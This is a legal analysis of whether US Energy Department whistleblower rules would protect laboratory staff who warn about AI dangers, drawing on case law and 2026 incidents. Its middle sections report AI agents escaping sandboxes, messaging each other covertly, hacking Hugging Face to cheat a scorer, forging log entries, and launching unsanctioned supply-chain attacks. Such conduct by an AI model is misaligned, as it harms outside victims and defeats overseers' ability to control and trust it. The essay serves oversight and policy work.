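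Marmolejos did reject one of the programme manager's reasons, the bar against complaints by employees who improperly reveal classified information. Marmolejos held that the bar applies only when an employee reveals the information while making a disclosure to a recipient listed in Part 708. Journals are not listed, so publication did not trigger the bar. But this helped Doyle very little, because publication in a journal is not a protected disclosure.

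Los Alamos dismissed Doyle on July 8, 2014, two weeks after the ruling. The laboratory said the dismissal was part of a series of layoffs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 40* (2014). Doyle blamed the article. The Center for Public Integrity's *Fired Los Alamos nuclear expert files appeal* (2014) reported that he appealed to Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz in August. In another Center for Public Integrity article (2014), he said he could not even give the title of what he had written because doing so might breach his nondisclosure agreement.

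The department's leaders supported Doyle in principle. Frank Klotz, who ran its nuclear weapons agency, asked the inspector general to look into the dismissal. Marmolejos, who had signed the June ruling, told Doyle's lawyer in September that the leadership would not tolerate dismissals for "the views expressed in scholarly publications". This policy statement gave Doyle no legal claim. The department accepted a second complaint from him in November, and mediation began in January, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 2*. The first session produced no agreement, and no published ruling on his dismissal appears to have followed.

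The June ruling did not address whether the article revealed a danger, but it is hard to see how it could have passed that test. Nuclear war would be an extremely grave harm, but *Chambers* also requires considering how likely the harm is and how soon it may come, and a general case against deterrence does not point to any particular event. The article also did not accuse anyone of breaking a law. The mismanagement test would not have helped, because governments and scholars have argued about deterrence for decades, with reasonable people on both sides.

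A laboratory researcher would be in much the same position if she published an essay arguing that the department should stop building advanced AI because the technology may escape human control. Neither Part 708 nor section 4712 is likely to protect the essay, even if she is right and her laboratory has no good reason to punish her. But holding that view would not weaken a specific report she made about one dangerous system.

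### A safety manager who won on missing records

The Office of Hearings and Appeals protects people who raise safety concerns, but in its most detailed recent ruling the employee won on the illegality test, not the danger test. The employee, Addam Pack, was a safety manager for Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, a subcontractor on a construction project at the Idaho National Laboratory site. He started in September 2024 and soon noticed workers wearing various kinds of respirators. He could not find records showing that anyone had tested the fit or checked that the workers were medically able to wear them.

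Pack also measured high noise levels. An Energy Department safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, requires contractors to run a hearing conservation programme once average noise over an eight-hour shift reaches 85 decibels. Kiewit's industrial hygienist thought the company could factor in workers' ear protection. Pack disagreed and quoted a written policy clarification from the department. His manager told him to "stop debating" and follow the hygienist's direction.

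In December 2024 Pack told his managers that Kiewit had no adequate respirator records for any of its workers, and he recommended suspending respirator use. He complained to the company's safety hotline in March 2025. Kiewit dismissed him on April 4, citing a lack of work.

On May 8, 2026, Administrative Judge Kristin Martin ruled for Addam Pack in the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Addam Pack*. She found that five of his reports revealed what he reasonably believed were substantial violations. She reasoned that a violation can be substantial if an employer fails to comply with a whole component of a regulatory scheme, such as keeping required records. The office had also set a low bar in earlier cases, where it counted as substantial a failure to run one employee's background check and employees' use of a company's internet connection to send sexually explicit material.

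Pack would have had a harder time with the danger test than with the illegality test, under which the missing exposure records were themselves the violation. When asked at the hearing whether any worker had been overexposed, he said he could not be certain, because nobody had the records that would show it. Silica dust can cause incurable lung disease, so he might have won on danger too, but Kiewit would have contested how likely the harm was.

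This could help an AI tester a great deal. Suppose the laboratory's contract incorporates a regulation that requires it to keep activity logs for any automated system on a sensitive network, and managers let an AI agent run without them. The tester could report the missing logs without proving that the agent had done anything harmful. But she will often have trouble finding such a rule. Pack could rely on a figure of 85 decibels in Part 851, whereas a tester who finds that a model ignored a shutdown command in three runs out of a hundred may have no regulation that sets an acceptable rate.

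Martin's approach is hard to reconcile with the Doyle ruling. Marmolejos rejected Doyle's claim because it was debatable. Martin accepted that reasonable people might disagree about how to apply the noise limit, but he still protected Pack's reports because Pack needed only a reasonable belief. The difference may be that a written department policy supported Pack, while the Energy and State departments had both reviewed Doyle's article and ruled against him. A tester who thinks her laboratory has misread a rule would be wise to look for the department's interpretation before she complains.

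Three smaller points in the case matter for AI work:

- Martin did not count two of Pack's alleged warnings, a phone call to the Office of Hearings and Appeals and a conversation with a company lawyer, because he had no evidence of them beyond his own testimony.
- In an earlier order she had held that denying him access to noise data was not retaliation by itself, since it did not affect his pay or conditions and he had not claimed that it stopped him from doing his job. A tester who loses access to a model after a warning should explain how that prevents her from working.
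- Part 708 aims only to restore what the employee lost. Martin refused to order Kiewit to appoint a "Culture Officer", and an award like Carpenter's punitive damages would be out of reach.

### A subcontractor who destroyed records without authority

The Office of Hearings and Appeals also decides section 4712 complaints for the department, after the inspector general investigates. Its decision *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026), issued on September 3, granted relief to a former deputy project manager at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. Christopher worked for TFE, a subcontractor that managed the plant's records.

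Christopher reported that a TFE records manager had been authorising the destruction of records without the federal approval that regulations required. Christopher was not an expert on those regulations, but his supervisor, who was, shared his concern. The records manager had also admitted to Christopher that he did not know whether the site had ever received the approval. The office held that these facts were enough to make Christopher's belief reasonable. By the same reasoning, a laboratory engineer with no training in model evaluation could rely on a qualified colleague's reading of a test result, provided the engineer knew of no obvious reason to doubt it.

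Christopher also complained that some employees were accumulating time off through an unwritten and unverifiable system. The inspector general thought this complaint was protected, but the office disagreed because Christopher had not identified a particular rule that applied or explained how loose timekeeping could seriously threaten the plant's mission.

The office also refused to count a meeting at which, Christopher said, he had warned a federal records officer of "significant violations". He conceded that he had not explained how the records manager's conduct broke the regulations, and the officer remembered only a complaint that the manager was incompetent. A department official could easily miss a warning about an AI agent in the same way. If a tester says that the engineer in charge of the agent is careless, the official may take this for a personnel dispute.

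The biggest drawback of this route was delay. TFE dismissed Christopher in January 2020, and the inspector general did not report until June 2026. He waited more than six and a half years for a decision in his favour, compared with about 13 months for Pack. A tester in the same position may need to use her right to go to court after 210 days.

### Managers who rewrote a finding at Pacific Northwest

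Aleta Busselman did go to court. She had worked for more than 30 years at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, run by the nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute, where she led a team that investigated the causes of serious problems. In December 2016 Battelle authorised a $530,000 payment to a fraudster posing as a subcontractor. Her team concluded that the root cause was management's failure to define adequate controls.

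Battelle's chief financial officer thought this wording made managers look bad, but Busselman objected in writing to changing it. The final report in April 2017 said instead that managers had concentrated on fraud by insiders and that controls on outside fraud were "less than adequate". On April 11 Battelle moved her to another position. She sued under section 4712 in July 2018, and by October a judge had refused to dismiss the case (Associated Press, 2018).

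Battelle then asked for judgment without a trial. Judge Salvador Mendoza Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington refused in *Busselman v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2019). Battelle argued that Busselman had complained only about a breach of internal policy and had never mentioned gross mismanagement or a violation of law. Mendoza answered that she did not need "magic words". Evidence suggested that the policy existed to comply with Battelle's contract and federal regulations, so an objection based on the policy also concerned the contract and regulations. The Energy Department would also rely on the report to decide how to respond to the fraud.

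At this stage Mendoza had to read the evidence in Busselman's favour, and he decided only that a jury could find for her. Still, of these cases, hers most resembles a dispute over an AI test. Suppose a laboratory's testers find that poor supervision let a model access files it should not have, and managers soften that conclusion before the department reads it. A tester who objects could argue, as Busselman did, that managers with a conflict of interest are distorting information the department needs. She would not have to show that the model had endangered anyone.

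### How far civil-service precedent applies

None of these cases involved AI or was decided on the danger test. A tester who relied on danger alone would therefore need to persuade the tribunal to follow cases such as *Chambers*, which arose under a different law.

She would have a good chance of doing so under section 4712. The statute expressly adopts the Whistleblower Protection Act's burdens of proof. Mendoza used cases under that Act to interpret the shared tests because there were few under section 4712. In Christopher's case, the Department of Energy likewise took its definition of reasonable belief from the White litigation.

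Part 708 is more independent of the Act. Kiewit argued that precedent under the Act bound the Office of Hearings and Appeals, including the old *Huffman* rule on normal duties. Pack's job was to find safety problems, so that rule could have defeated his claim. Martin held that the Act's case law can guide the office but does not bind it, because Part 708 is a separate rule whose authority does not come from the Act. A federal court in Ohio had taken a similar view of the job-duties rule in 2017. Martin added that it made no sense to follow precedents that Congress had overturned as contrary to its intent.

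This independence can also hurt employees. In a 2014 case, Edward Gallrein asked the office to apply the more generous standards that Congress had given civil servants in 2012, and the office refused. Under Part 708, the office also words the reasonable belief test a little differently, asking whether a reasonable person in the employee's position, with the same level of experience, could believe that the report revealed one of the listed problems. For a specialist in AI testing, this test will probably produce much the same result as the White formula, since both depend partly on what she knew.

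Martin's ruling on job duties is especially valuable to AI testers. But it is only an initial decision, and either side could appeal to the office's director once Martin had settled the remedy.

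## Unsafe model behaviour and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts of what the agents did and what staff could have noticed beforehand. We can use the dates and logs in those accounts to examine whether a laboratory employee who warned about such an evaluation would have met the danger test.

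### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer by itself, for example by writing and running programs. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet.

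The agents got online by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of the company's servers, copy four private code repositories, and obtain more credentials and some internal data.

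METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and attacked it anyway. This was misalignment, since the agents used means that OpenAI did not intend.

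METR's counts are estimates. Its team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to AI tools that it said were often unreliable. OpenAI's own report gives no count of the attackers, but the company accepted METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An employee who worried only about what customers might do with a finished product would have missed this risk.

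### The signs that came first

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The table lists the most relevant events from OpenAI's technical report and adds what each could have contributed to a warning.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it could have added to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | An agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file it needed | Agents will use strangers' credentials on outside services |
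| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the internal software service; around then, a team at OpenAI noticed some disallowed internet access | The isolation does not work |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Managers know of the problem and the test is still running |
| July 5 | Responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the software service | The agents can defeat more than one kind of control |
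| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after fixing the flaws it had found | Any harm could come within days |

OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it did not connect them at the time. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, although another team had seen some of that activity in May.

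### Three warnings from a laboratory tester

Suppose a national laboratory had run this test on its own network, with the same events on the same dates. One of the laboratory contractor's testers writes to a manager whose job includes dealing with misconduct, which makes the manager a permitted recipient under both Part 708 and section 4712, but what she can say depends on when she writes.

If she had sent only a *general warning* in April that models like these may escape from their tests, neither law would probably protect it. She would have named no model, no weakness in the sandbox and nobody who might get hurt, so a tribunal could not apply the *Chambers* factors of likelihood, timing and nature of harm. Chambers was in the same position when she said she feared that a visitor might die. The agents' later escape would make no difference, because protection under both laws depends on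 what she reasonably believed when she wrote.

The same sentence would be better supported today, since anyone who follows the subject now knows that agents have escaped from tests. But she would still need to connect those incidents to her own laboratory, perhaps by pointing out that it gives agents the same kind of shared software service. Repeating public facts also poses a difficulty. In 2012 Congress provided that a civil servant does not lose protection because someone had already disclosed the information, but neither Part 708 nor section 4712 appears to contain an equivalent rule.

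By July 6 she could have sent a *log report*. In it she might have written that agents had got round the laboratory's controls by two routes since May, that one had used a stranger's Hugging Face credential, and that the tests would restart the next day with only the known flaws fixed. This report is much stronger on likelihood because the behaviour had already happened more than once. It is also strong on timing, because the real agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed, and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

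The laboratory's best answer would be that it had just fixed the problem. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new tests, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests agents could make to the software service. A tribunal might then compare her with the psychologist in *Herman*, who complained about a missing safeguard when another was available. She could reply that the repairs closed particular routes but did not address the agents' tendency to look for new ones. That would be persuasive only if she had included the evidence for it in the report.

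Her colleagues' lack of concern would not defeat her claim, even if they honestly thought the test could continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. A tribunal should not hold it against her that she did not know about another team's observations from May if they were in files she had no reason to open.

She would have to be careful with the logs. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, because the agents had learned to make one command look like another. The false entries METR saw were small tests of the technique. Even so, a report that rests on a single transcript is easier to attack than one that also cites the server's own records or a service failure that everybody noticed.

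On July 14 she could have sent a *post-attack report*. Likelihood would no longer be in dispute, and the danger was continuing, because OpenAI's agents kept attacking the company's internal network until July 19. If she waited until August, the laboratory could argue that she was describing a past event. In *Chambers*, past accidents were evidence of a danger that continued as long as the parkway was short of officers. After the laboratory had stopped the agents and Hugging Face had replaced its credentials, she would need to identify something that could still go wrong, such as a plan to restart the test with the same model and controls.

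The victim of an attack most needs to hear about it, but neither law lists victims as recipients of protected disclosures. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the break-in. If the laboratory's managers hesitated and the tester called Hugging Face herself, neither law would probably protect that call. She could report to the FBI, which is an eligible recipient under section 4712 but probably not under Part 708.

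Each message offers stronger evidence than the last that harm is likely, but the kind of harm stays the same. On July 14, as on July 6, she would be reporting that agents had broken into computers and taken data, and nobody had reported an injury. Under either law, she would have to explain why that endangers anyone's health or safety.

### What a measured rate can add

Likelihood is the factor a tester can measure. On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so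 in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

Even if the chance of an attack in each run is modest, the chance of at least one attack can be large over many runs. If the chance in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Ten runs would give about a 48% chance at Sol's rate and about a 97% chance at Astra's. *Chambers* set no minimum probability, but it would be hard to dismiss either risk as speculative if the laboratory planned to run the same test on the same model.

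In the Hugging Face attack, the agents shared credentials and techniques, so one agent's discovery made it easier for hundreds of others to attack. Because that calculation treats each run as separate, it could give the wrong probability in such a case. It also does not estimate how far the damage would spread after the first success.

The laboratory would also have good reasons to question the rates. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may notice signs that it is in a simulation and behave differently than it would on a real network. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block attacks. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. A human supervisor could have refused, but an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems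 were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally.

How much these objections matter depends on the laboratory's set-up. If it turns off the classifiers and leaves agents to work overnight without supervision, it has recreated much of AISI's set-up, and the rates are useful evidence. If it lets scientists use Astra to tidy their code with every safeguard switched on, the 29.2% rate is of little use to a tribunal. The tester should say which situation applies and give the number of runs, since three attacks in ten runs are weaker evidence than thirty in a hundred.

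Evidence from real networks would answer the objection about simulation, and AISI had an incident of its own that provides some. It ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with agents based on several models, and found that in 10 runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. A tester could not simply apply that rate to whatever model her laboratory uses, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

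In contrast to AISI's simulation result, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, based on OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Both findings could be right, since a model can behave better overall but worse in one kind of situation. The tester may reasonably rely on AISI's result, especially if the simulation more closely resembles her own laboratory's work. But a disinterested observer would know about OpenAI's finding, so the tester would do well to mention it and explain why she gives it less weight.

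She should distinguish how often a model misbehaves from how much it can do. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, whereas Sol had failed every time. AISI had told the models to do this, so the result is not evidence that they would do it unasked. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

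Still, the result would help a tester whose own logs already show a model ignoring its limits. If the laboratory said that its network would stop such a model, she could point to a network with serious defences that failed to stop one.

### Whether a computer intrusion endangers health or safety

No tribunal appears to have decided whether breaking into a computer is, by itself, a danger to public health or safety. This is probably the biggest legal obstacle for anyone who reports an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

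The ordinary meaning of "danger to public health and safety" favours the employer. When agents copy a company's code and passwords, the company loses property and its users may lose privacy, but nobody's health suffers. The dangers that tribunals accepted in the civil-service cases included traffic accidents, drunk driving, landmines and live ammunition, all of which can injure or kill. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the Senate, would add danger to national security to the usual wording about public health and safety, which suggests that its sponsors did not think that wording covered every serious threat. But a bill from 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in an earlier law.

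The employee's best reply is that, in common usage, "public safety" includes protection from crime. The Merit Systems Protection Board protected Chambers's statement that drug dealers were returning to smaller parks, without requiring her to identify anyone they had hurt. By analogy, agents that break into a widely used service also expose the public to crime. A tribunal could accept this, but the analogy is imperfect because stolen credentials usually don't create the risk of violence that drug dealing brings to a park.

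A tester would be unwise to rely on that argument alone. She has a better chance if she explains what the computer controls and who would be physically hurt if it failed. Those facts varied considerably across the incidents of 2026.

OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, describes theft and unauthorised access, not corrupted medical models. Agents with enough access might have corrupted a model that a hospital later used, and a patient might then have received the wrong treatment, but each of those steps would be a guess, and a tribunal would probably call the argument speculative.

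In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. An intrusion into health statistics does not by itself endanger anyone's health, so the employee would have to show that the same weakness exposed something that doctors or patients depend on.

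The case of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, is closer. In December, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that some of the department's online services had been down for days after an AI-powered hack. People who live on benefits can go without food or heating if payments stop. An employee who warned of such an attack could plausibly argue that it endangered health, provided she had evidence that it would stop payments and not only take down web pages.

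Unsafe model behaviour can cause physical harm more directly at a laboratory. Suppose the tester's log report shows that the agents obtained a password that also opens the ventilation controls in a building where staff handle toxic chemicals. She can then explain who might get hurt and how, and her warning resembles the nuclear engineer's warning about a reactor's cooling system. Under section 4712 she would want to show that visitors or neighbours were at risk as well as staff.

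The laboratory might answer that its building controls are on a separate network. That would be a strong answer if true, so she should check before she writes. If she cannot show any path to physical harm, the danger test is the wrong one for her, however alarming the logs are. The illegality test might serve her better, although it is uncertain whether anyone violates the law when an agent breaks in.

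### A safety engineer's warning about robots

It is much easier to explain why a robot could hurt someone. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. On November 21, 2025, he sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California, claiming that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also claims that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

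Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. He wants a jury trial, compensation and punitive damages. KM Journal reports that Figure told CNBC it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. No court appears to have ruled on his claims, so the case can illustrate the issue but doesn't set a precedent.

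Part 708 and section 4712 would cover Figure's employees only if the company did qualifying federal work. But if a laboratory engineer gave the same warning as Gruendel about a robot that carries samples around a chemistry building, she would not have to argue about the meaning of "safety", because a fractured skull is plainly a substantial harm. She could measure the robot's force and compare it with what a skull can withstand, much as Braga did with landmines and body armour.

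She would still have to show how likely harm was and how soon it could happen. A powerful robot behind a locked barrier, with a working emergency stop, may endanger nobody. If she could show that the robot had moved without warning while technicians were within reach, and that the laboratory planned to use it again on Monday, her report would probably satisfy Part 708. It would probably also satisfy section 4712 if the technicians count as the public.

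A single warning can also be of both kinds. If the log report showed that escaped agents could send commands to this robot, the tester would be describing a danger that any tribunal would recognise.

### Is a laboratory employee's protection unclear?

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Tech Policy Press), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face attack to argue for new legislation. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had spotted the risk beforehand, believed it was a substantial and specific danger to the public, and told a government body. They write that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings about such dangers but covers only government employees, while protections for private-sector workers generally depend on specific kinds of wrongdoing that AI safety warnings tend not to involve.

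The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The gap in coverage is much smaller for staff at the national laboratories, though, because Part 708 and section 4712 both have a danger test. Staff would still have to choose the "government body" carefully, since a warning to CISA might not be protected under either law.

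Some OpenAI staff may have more protection than the article suggests. In 2025 OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the statute that protects defence contractors' employees also covers warnings about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Like section 4712, it does not expressly require the danger to relate to the contract, so an OpenAI employee could try to use it for a warning about an internal test. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument, since doing so would turn a law about government contracting into a general safety law for any company with a government customer.

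The kind of harm that counts remains unclear for laboratory staff. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, and in *Chambers* more accidents on a single parkway were enough. But if an employee reports agents stealing data from a company on the other side of the country, a tribunal could accept that the losses would run to millions of dollars, that the attack was days away and that she had the logs to prove it, and still decide that nobody's health or safety was at stake.

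## Dangerous capabilities that have not yet caused harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already misbehaved before anyone needed to warn about them. A tester often has less evidence. She asks a model for something dangerous and the model supplies it, but nobody gets hurt because she is only testing it. To meet the danger test, she has to explain how that answer could lead to an injury.

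### A capability is not yet a danger

Plutonium stored at a weapons laboratory could do enormous harm, but an employee who reports only that it exists has revealed no danger. An employee who reports that the vault door doesn't lock probably has. A dangerous capability in a model is similar, because it can hurt people only if someone wants to use it, gets access to the model, gets past its safeguards and then succeeds in the physical world.

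A warning about a model can report four things, and each helps with a different part of the *Chambers* test. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the warning reports | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | The model gave a correct method for making a known toxin | How serious the harm could be |
| The safeguards | The filter meant to block such answers missed 30 of 100 test requests | How likely a user is to get the answer |
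| The release plan | On Monday the laboratory will open the model to 2,000 outside users | How soon harm could occur |
| The people at risk | Those users can also run the robotic chemistry bench next to the visitor centre | Whose health is in danger, and how |

A warning that reports only a dangerous capability would probably not be protected, because it shows how serious the harm could be but not how it would happen.

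One Energy Department case is similar, although it concerned a capability that the government was about to lose. Standley, a department employee, objected to cancelling SABRS3, a sensor project for detecting nuclear detonations, and argued that the loss would endanger the public. The Federal Circuit ruled against him in *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017). According to Midpage, the court considered the alleged harms speculative and not substantial or specific enough. Standley lost at the preliminary stage, which Johnston had survived. Detecting nuclear explosions matters, but losing the sensor could hurt people only if someone first detonated a nuclear weapon.

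### What Anthropic found about weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, contains the kind of evidence a tester might rely on. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is generally available, with filters that block risky biology and cyber requests or pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

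Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

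The main human trials were small:

- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.
- Seven chemists with PhDs worked on a new chemical agent with the model's help, and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly, though it also made arithmetic errors and invented quantities.
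- Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The model also scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221.

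These results would help a tester show that the potential harm is substantial. They would also help her show that her belief is reasonable, because a laboratory would struggle to call the risk far-fetched when the model's developer takes it seriously.

These results are much weaker evidence that harm is likely. The red teams and the two weapons trials used an early version of the model with its safeguards removed, so their results do not show what the public could get from Fable 5. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the designs would work. The crop exercise had no comparison group without AI, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgement.

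Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk from new weapons low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model. It thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

A laboratory would quote the word "low" from Anthropic's assessment. The tester could answer that the assessment covered Anthropic's own safeguards, which were filters on the public product and vetting for anyone with other access. If a national laboratory with access to Mythos 5 let 300 summer students share one login, the assessment would no longer apply, and the tester could report the shared login as a failed safeguard.

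In September Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. A tester could cite this review if her laboratory treated Anthropic's judgement as final, though the review would not prove that judgement wrong.

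### What the network-attack tests measured

AISI tests whether models can attack computer networks. In one simulation, called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

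AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The Cooling Tower result may matter more to a tribunal because industrial controls run machinery that can injure people, while an office network usually does not. But early versions of Mythos 5 failed to complete Cooling Tower when AISI tested them.

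Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). A tester should also check how the model succeeded, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The larger problem is that these success rates come from attacks AISI ordered, on networks the model had already entered. Unlike AISI's later simulations with Astra, they do not measure how often a model attacks without being told to. They also do not estimate how often a criminal would try. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model.

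Defences helped at first. AISI told Anthropic that no model had completed Doing Life, a similar network with antivirus software and a few other basic protections, although the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. By December, the two Astra models had taken over a much better-defended simulation, so a laboratory could no longer rely on the earlier result.

These tests would be most useful to a tester whose own network resembles one of the simulations. Suppose her laboratory runs an old, unmonitored network that controls a cooling plant, and an outsider already has a stolen password. The tester could compare the simulated attack with her own network's defences, and Braga's warning was protected because it made that kind of comparison. If she knew only that a model had beaten a simulated network, a tribunal could not judge the danger to anyone in particular.

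Limits on access may only postpone the danger. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability. A tester could still cite the finding to argue that harm could come soon. The laboratory could reply that if everyone will have the capability by next year, its own release may add little to the danger.

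### A trial with 153 novices

A model can give accurate answers about biology without enabling a beginner to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

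The researchers randomly gave 77 people internet access and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only internet access. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them the biology.

The study found no significant difference in its primary outcome. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

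The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

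Once this trial was published, a laboratory could use it against a tester who had reported that a 2025 chatbot would let any amateur make a virus. A disinterested observer would then know about the trial, and she would need to explain why she still believed otherwise. The trial would help the laboratory much less in a dispute over a 2026 model, because participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams, not beginners.

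A tester could not base a claim on the figure of 1.4 either, because it compares people with AI to people without it and does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack. The participants also worked in an equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, while a real attacker would have to find both.

### One in a thousand against one in two

None of these studies gives a probability that a particular release will hurt anyone. Suppose a tester did have such a figure, and had to choose which of two invented dangers to report:

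- Releasing a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that harms 10,000 people.
- A faulty robot in the visitor centre has a 1-in-2 chance of injuring one person this year.

Expected harm is the chance of injury multiplied by the number of people. For the model, that is 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 people a year, and for the robot it is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. On average the model is 20 times as harmful, assuming for simplicity that the injuries are equally bad.

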